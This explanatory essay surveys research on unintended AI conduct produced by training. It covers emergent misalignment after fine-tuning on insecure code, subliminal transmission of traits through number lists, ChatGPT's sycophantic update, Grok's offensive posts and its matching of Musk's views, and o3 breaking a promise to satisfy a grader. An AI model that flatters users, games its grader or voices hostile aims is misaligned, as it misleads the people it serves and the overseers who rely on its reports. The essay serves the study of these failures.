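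Models now do much better on text questions of this sort. SimpleBench asks more than 200 questions about everyday situations, many with a trick in them. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. On the test's website, the statement that people beat every model is now crossed out.

Models have more trouble with consistency and vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four similar versions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and the different versions. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter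 measure, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The same model guessed on 59% of the facts it didn't know, so a model that answers easy questions consistently can evidently still guess when it doesn't know the answer.

Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. For a company that wants to automate a routine task, though, the stricter measure is the relevant one. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued, in their account of AI as a normal technology, that good average scores can hide unreliable behaviour.

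Questions about what a picture shows accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text, plausibly because detail gets lost when the system turns a picture into numbers. A model can use written reasoning to spell out a word whose letters it learned in training, but not to recover a visual detail, such as a wisp of steam, that was lost before the picture reached it.

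*HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 short questions in seven categories, also found consistent weaknesses in AI models on visual tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes questions such as how many separate regions a drawing has. Three people averaged 96.1% on its 85 questions, while GPT-5.5 got 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, despite Fable's high scores on reasoning and programming. Both models are some months old, and newer ones may do better.

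People with the software view can suggest that few captions on the web record which mugs are steaming, and people with the rapid-progress view can suggest that the next model will see better. Either may turn out to be right, but neither view gave people much reason to expect that a system would be worse at counting shapes than at writing software. The six models in that last test also tended to succeed on different questions, so it is less likely that a single gap in the data, shared by all six, explains their errors.

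## Unintended conduct that training produces

Some AI models fail at things they are able to do. For example, a chatbot that could give honest advice flatters the user instead, or a coding agent that could write a working program cheats on the tests. These failures differ from those in which a model lacks an ability, such as seeing the steam on a coffee mug, or guesses at a fact it lacks, such as a stranger's birthday.

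People who take the software view expect unintended conduct to have a visible cause. If a chatbot insults customers, they assume somebody told it to be rude or trained it on rude text, and that anyone who read the instructions and the data would find the fault. Researchers can test this by training a model on data with no sign of the conduct and seeing whether the model develops the conduct anyway.

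### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues described such a test in early 2025, in work that *Nature* later published. They retrained GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on about 6,000 programming requests answered with code containing security holes that the replies didn't mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users want.

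How often it happened depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer because those questions weren't chosen for their answers.

The security holes in the code were not enough to cause the hostility. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. In that version, the replies had the same holes, but the user had asked for insecure code for a purpose such as a computer security class. The two datasets differed in what the exchanges implied about the writer of the replies.

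Few specialists expected these results. Before publishing, Betley's group mixed the real results into a long list of possible ones and asked other researchers to judge how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising.

The leading explanation comes from an OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers got the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model gave a user who needed quick money a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect. Because a reward is just a number and carries far less information than a written example, the researchers suspect that the model already contained a general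 pattern of bad conduct and that training only had to select it.

They then compared the model's internal activity before and after the retraining. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the retrained models reduced them. This fits the simulator view well, since a person who slips security holes into a customer's code is a recognisable kind of character, and the model seems to have adopted that character's other traits.

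That character probably came from human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated similar patterns in four downloadable models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Defenders of the software view can fairly attribute the behavior to the data, but most large models train on stories about villains, and GPT-4o did not talk like one until it was trained on a few thousand pieces of bad code.

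Later work also found that the effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. The misalignment also appeared late in training. One of those two models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before its other answers had measurably changed. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it, and the model would still have learned at least 90% of the task. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment.

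Such remedies are less certain than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models seemed to recover almost at once when given good examples, but that much of the apparent recovery came from a difference in the length of the replies. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after common fixes, models can still behave badly in certain contexts, such as when prompts resemble the original coding tasks. A company that tested only ordinary conversation would miss this. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, it "remains contested" why such narrow data has such broad effects.

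### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Training can also produce unintended conduct when the data, unlike the insecure code, looks harmless to a person reading it. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025, in another study that later appeared in *Nature*. They told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found that misalignment could pass from a "teacher" model to a "student" in the same way.

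An independent team has reproduced the effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) tested preferences for politicians as well as animals, and used chess moves as well as numbers as training data. The most striking result came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. A student trained on ordinary number lists mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while one trained on lists from a teacher that favored Trump mentioned him in about 78%. Chess moves had a weaker effect. Some preferences had the opposite effect, and students of a teacher that favored elephants named elephants less often. Ministral 8B, a European model, was almost unaffected.

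The same researchers trained a simple classifier to tell lists written by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who check training data usually look for errors, insults or bias, and these lists have none.

### Why the trait passes

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original study's proof that training a student model on a teacher's output moves the student in the teacher's direction, whatever the output is about, if the two began with the same weights and certain other conditions hold.

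An invented model with two weights, *u* and *v*, illustrates how a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from unrelated data. The model's score for owls is *u*, and its score for the number 7 is *u* + *v*. Both weights start at 0. Making the teacher favor owls raises *u* to 1, which also raises its score for 7 to 1, so it writes more sevens. The student starts from the same zeros and learns to match the teacher's score for 7. Since *u* and *v* affect that score equally, training raises both to 0.5. This also raises the student's score for owls from 0 to 0.5, although it trained only on sevens.

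A student built differently might compute its score for 7 as *v* − *u*. To reach a score of 1, training raises *v* to 0.5 and lowers *u* to −0.5, which reduces the student's preference for owls. In a real network, the effect of changing one weight on each output depends on millions of other weights, so a model with different starting weights will usually learn the numbers without acquiring the preference for owls.

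In most experiments, models pass on little or none of a learned trait to models from another family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that after a Qwen model with a preference for cats taught OLMo, a model from another family, OLMo named cats 1.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) finds the same limit for a skill. A Qwen model that had learned to count letters passed some of that ability to a copy of the original model through answers to unrelated requests, but a student from another family showed no measurable gain.

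A shared starting point helps a lot but is not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with small models from the Pythia family, some of which share starting weights or the order of their training data. They counted the students that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and measured how much that animal's probability had risen.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those |
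|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

They also found that part of the hidden signal was in how often the teacher used each number. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect survived in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% did in OLMo. So a statistician comparing the lists with ordinary ones might sometimes notice an unusual preference for certain numbers, but couldn't tell that it stood for an elephant.

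Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it was fragile in other ways. For example, a student model that named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training did so only 13% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect while training all the weights, but in a very small model.

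Even a fragile effect casts doubt on the idea that people can judge training data by reading it, because developers often train new models on text from their own earlier ones, and the old and new models may well share a starting point. OpenAI thinks this practice helped to spread ChatGPT's references to goblins, though those were at least visible in the text.

### ChatGPT's flattery

In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

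OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, according to a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several scores, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a score based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

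Adding a useful score to training can produce unintended conduct. Suppose a frank reply gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.7 and 0.9. The frank reply has the higher main score, but the flattering one has the higher total when the two scores are added, 1.6 to 1.3.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
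| 10% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.76 |

At 10%, the frank reply still scores higher, and a developer would see no harm in the new score. But at 30%, training favours flattery in every conversation with the same trade-off.

ChatGPT began flattering people even though nobody told it to and OpenAI's written guidelines for the model discourage flattery. It did not learn to do this from false documents. The checks before launch did not reveal the problem. The update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as might be expected if it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

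### Grok's offensive posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update the night before had unexpectedly added outdated instructions, which stayed in place for 16 hours. One of them, quoted by Maginative, described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

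The software view explains this incident much better than it explains the flattery. Engineers could delete the written instruction behind the incident, and a person reading that instruction could see roughly what it might lead to. OpenAI also adjusted ChatGPT's system prompt as a stopgap against the flattery, but it had to return to an older version of the model to get rid of the behavior.

The fit isn't perfect. The instructions that xAI blamed asked for bluntness and did not mention Hitler, so the mention of Hitler came from the model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, judges that training and the material Grok collects probably both played a part. Czopek also reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, which was a deliberate choice rather than an accident of old code.

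A week later, xAI acknowledged a less offensive fault that no such instruction had caused. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it produced reasoning that as an AI it had no opinion, but that xAI had made it. It therefore searched for what the company or Musk had said on the subject and matched its answer to theirs. xAI changed the system prompt to discourage this, much as OpenAI did with the goblins in Codex.

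### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever a grader scores highly, so a model might learn to work out what will score well and produce it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

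The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run and made two copies of each. One copy trained on invented memos, articles and style guides in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other trained on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

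| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference in the grader's favour grew from 16 percentage points to 78, whereas a model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. The same thing happened with trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users or leaders, but their behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In one selected example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that a grader would reward an even one and gave an even one.

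These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the public never used them. As a side effect, the invented documents made both early copies break the promise less often than before, probably because so much text about honesty made the subject more salient. The result may not be general. On 4 December 2026, the LessWrong user vigji described in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or o3's may have been unusual, but one failed replication can't show which explanation is right.

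Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), published the day before, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits like these more or less common during reinforcement learning. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

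Simple counting makes the prediction plausible. In 1,000 rounds of training on a single kind of task, a trick that suits only that task can be rewarded every time, and so can the habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the same rounds are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each special trick can be rewarded only 10 times, while the general habit can still be rewarded 1,000 times. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar conclusion using a toy model and added that even a habit that starts out very rare can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

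If this is right, it undermines a standard remedy. Developers who find a model relying on a shortcut usually train it on more varied tasks until the shortcut no longer raises its score, but pleasing the grader raises the score on every task.

### Who could have predicted it

Defenders of the software view can reply that in each case somebody traced the conduct to something people had supplied, whether code, numbers, ratings, instructions or a grader, and they are right about the causes.

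A harder test is to ask who could have predicted the conduct from the input before anyone knew the result.

| Conduct | What people put in | Who could have predicted it from that |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's offensive posts | Instructions to be blunt and not to fear giving offence | Most careful readers, at least roughly |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Users' ratings as an extra reward | People who knew that users reward agreement, though not how far it would go |
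| Siding with the grader | Scores from an automatic grader | Theorists who had thought about what scoring encourages |
| Hostility after insecure code | About 6,000 replies with security holes | Almost nobody, judging by the researchers whom Betley's group asked |
| A love of owls | Lists of numbers | Nobody who had only the lists |

The people who did best in the middle rows reasoned about what a reward would encourage, rather than looking for faults in the data. This is closer to how an economist thinks about a bonus scheme than to how a programmer looks for a bug. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time before the update. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2023 about models that fit their behavior to what their graders reward, well before Højmark and colleagues measured it.

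The rapid-progress view is not much better at explaining why models trained on insecure code become hostile. Its supporters expect training to produce conduct that nobody designed, and the finding that insecure code affects mainly the largest models is consistent with their view. But their expectation would have fit just as well if the models had become kind.

Researchers can now predict some of these effects because they have seen them happen. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" pattern sometimes revealed a misaligned model before their ordinary tests did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before retraining to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward. Developers with the same access to a model's internal activity can use such warnings if they already know what kind of conduct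 to look for.

In response to its model's flattery, OpenAI promised to add tests for such behavior, to give more weight to testers who feel that something is off, and to delay a launch over problems with a model's personality as it would over a safety risk. It also warned that its tests would not catch everything.
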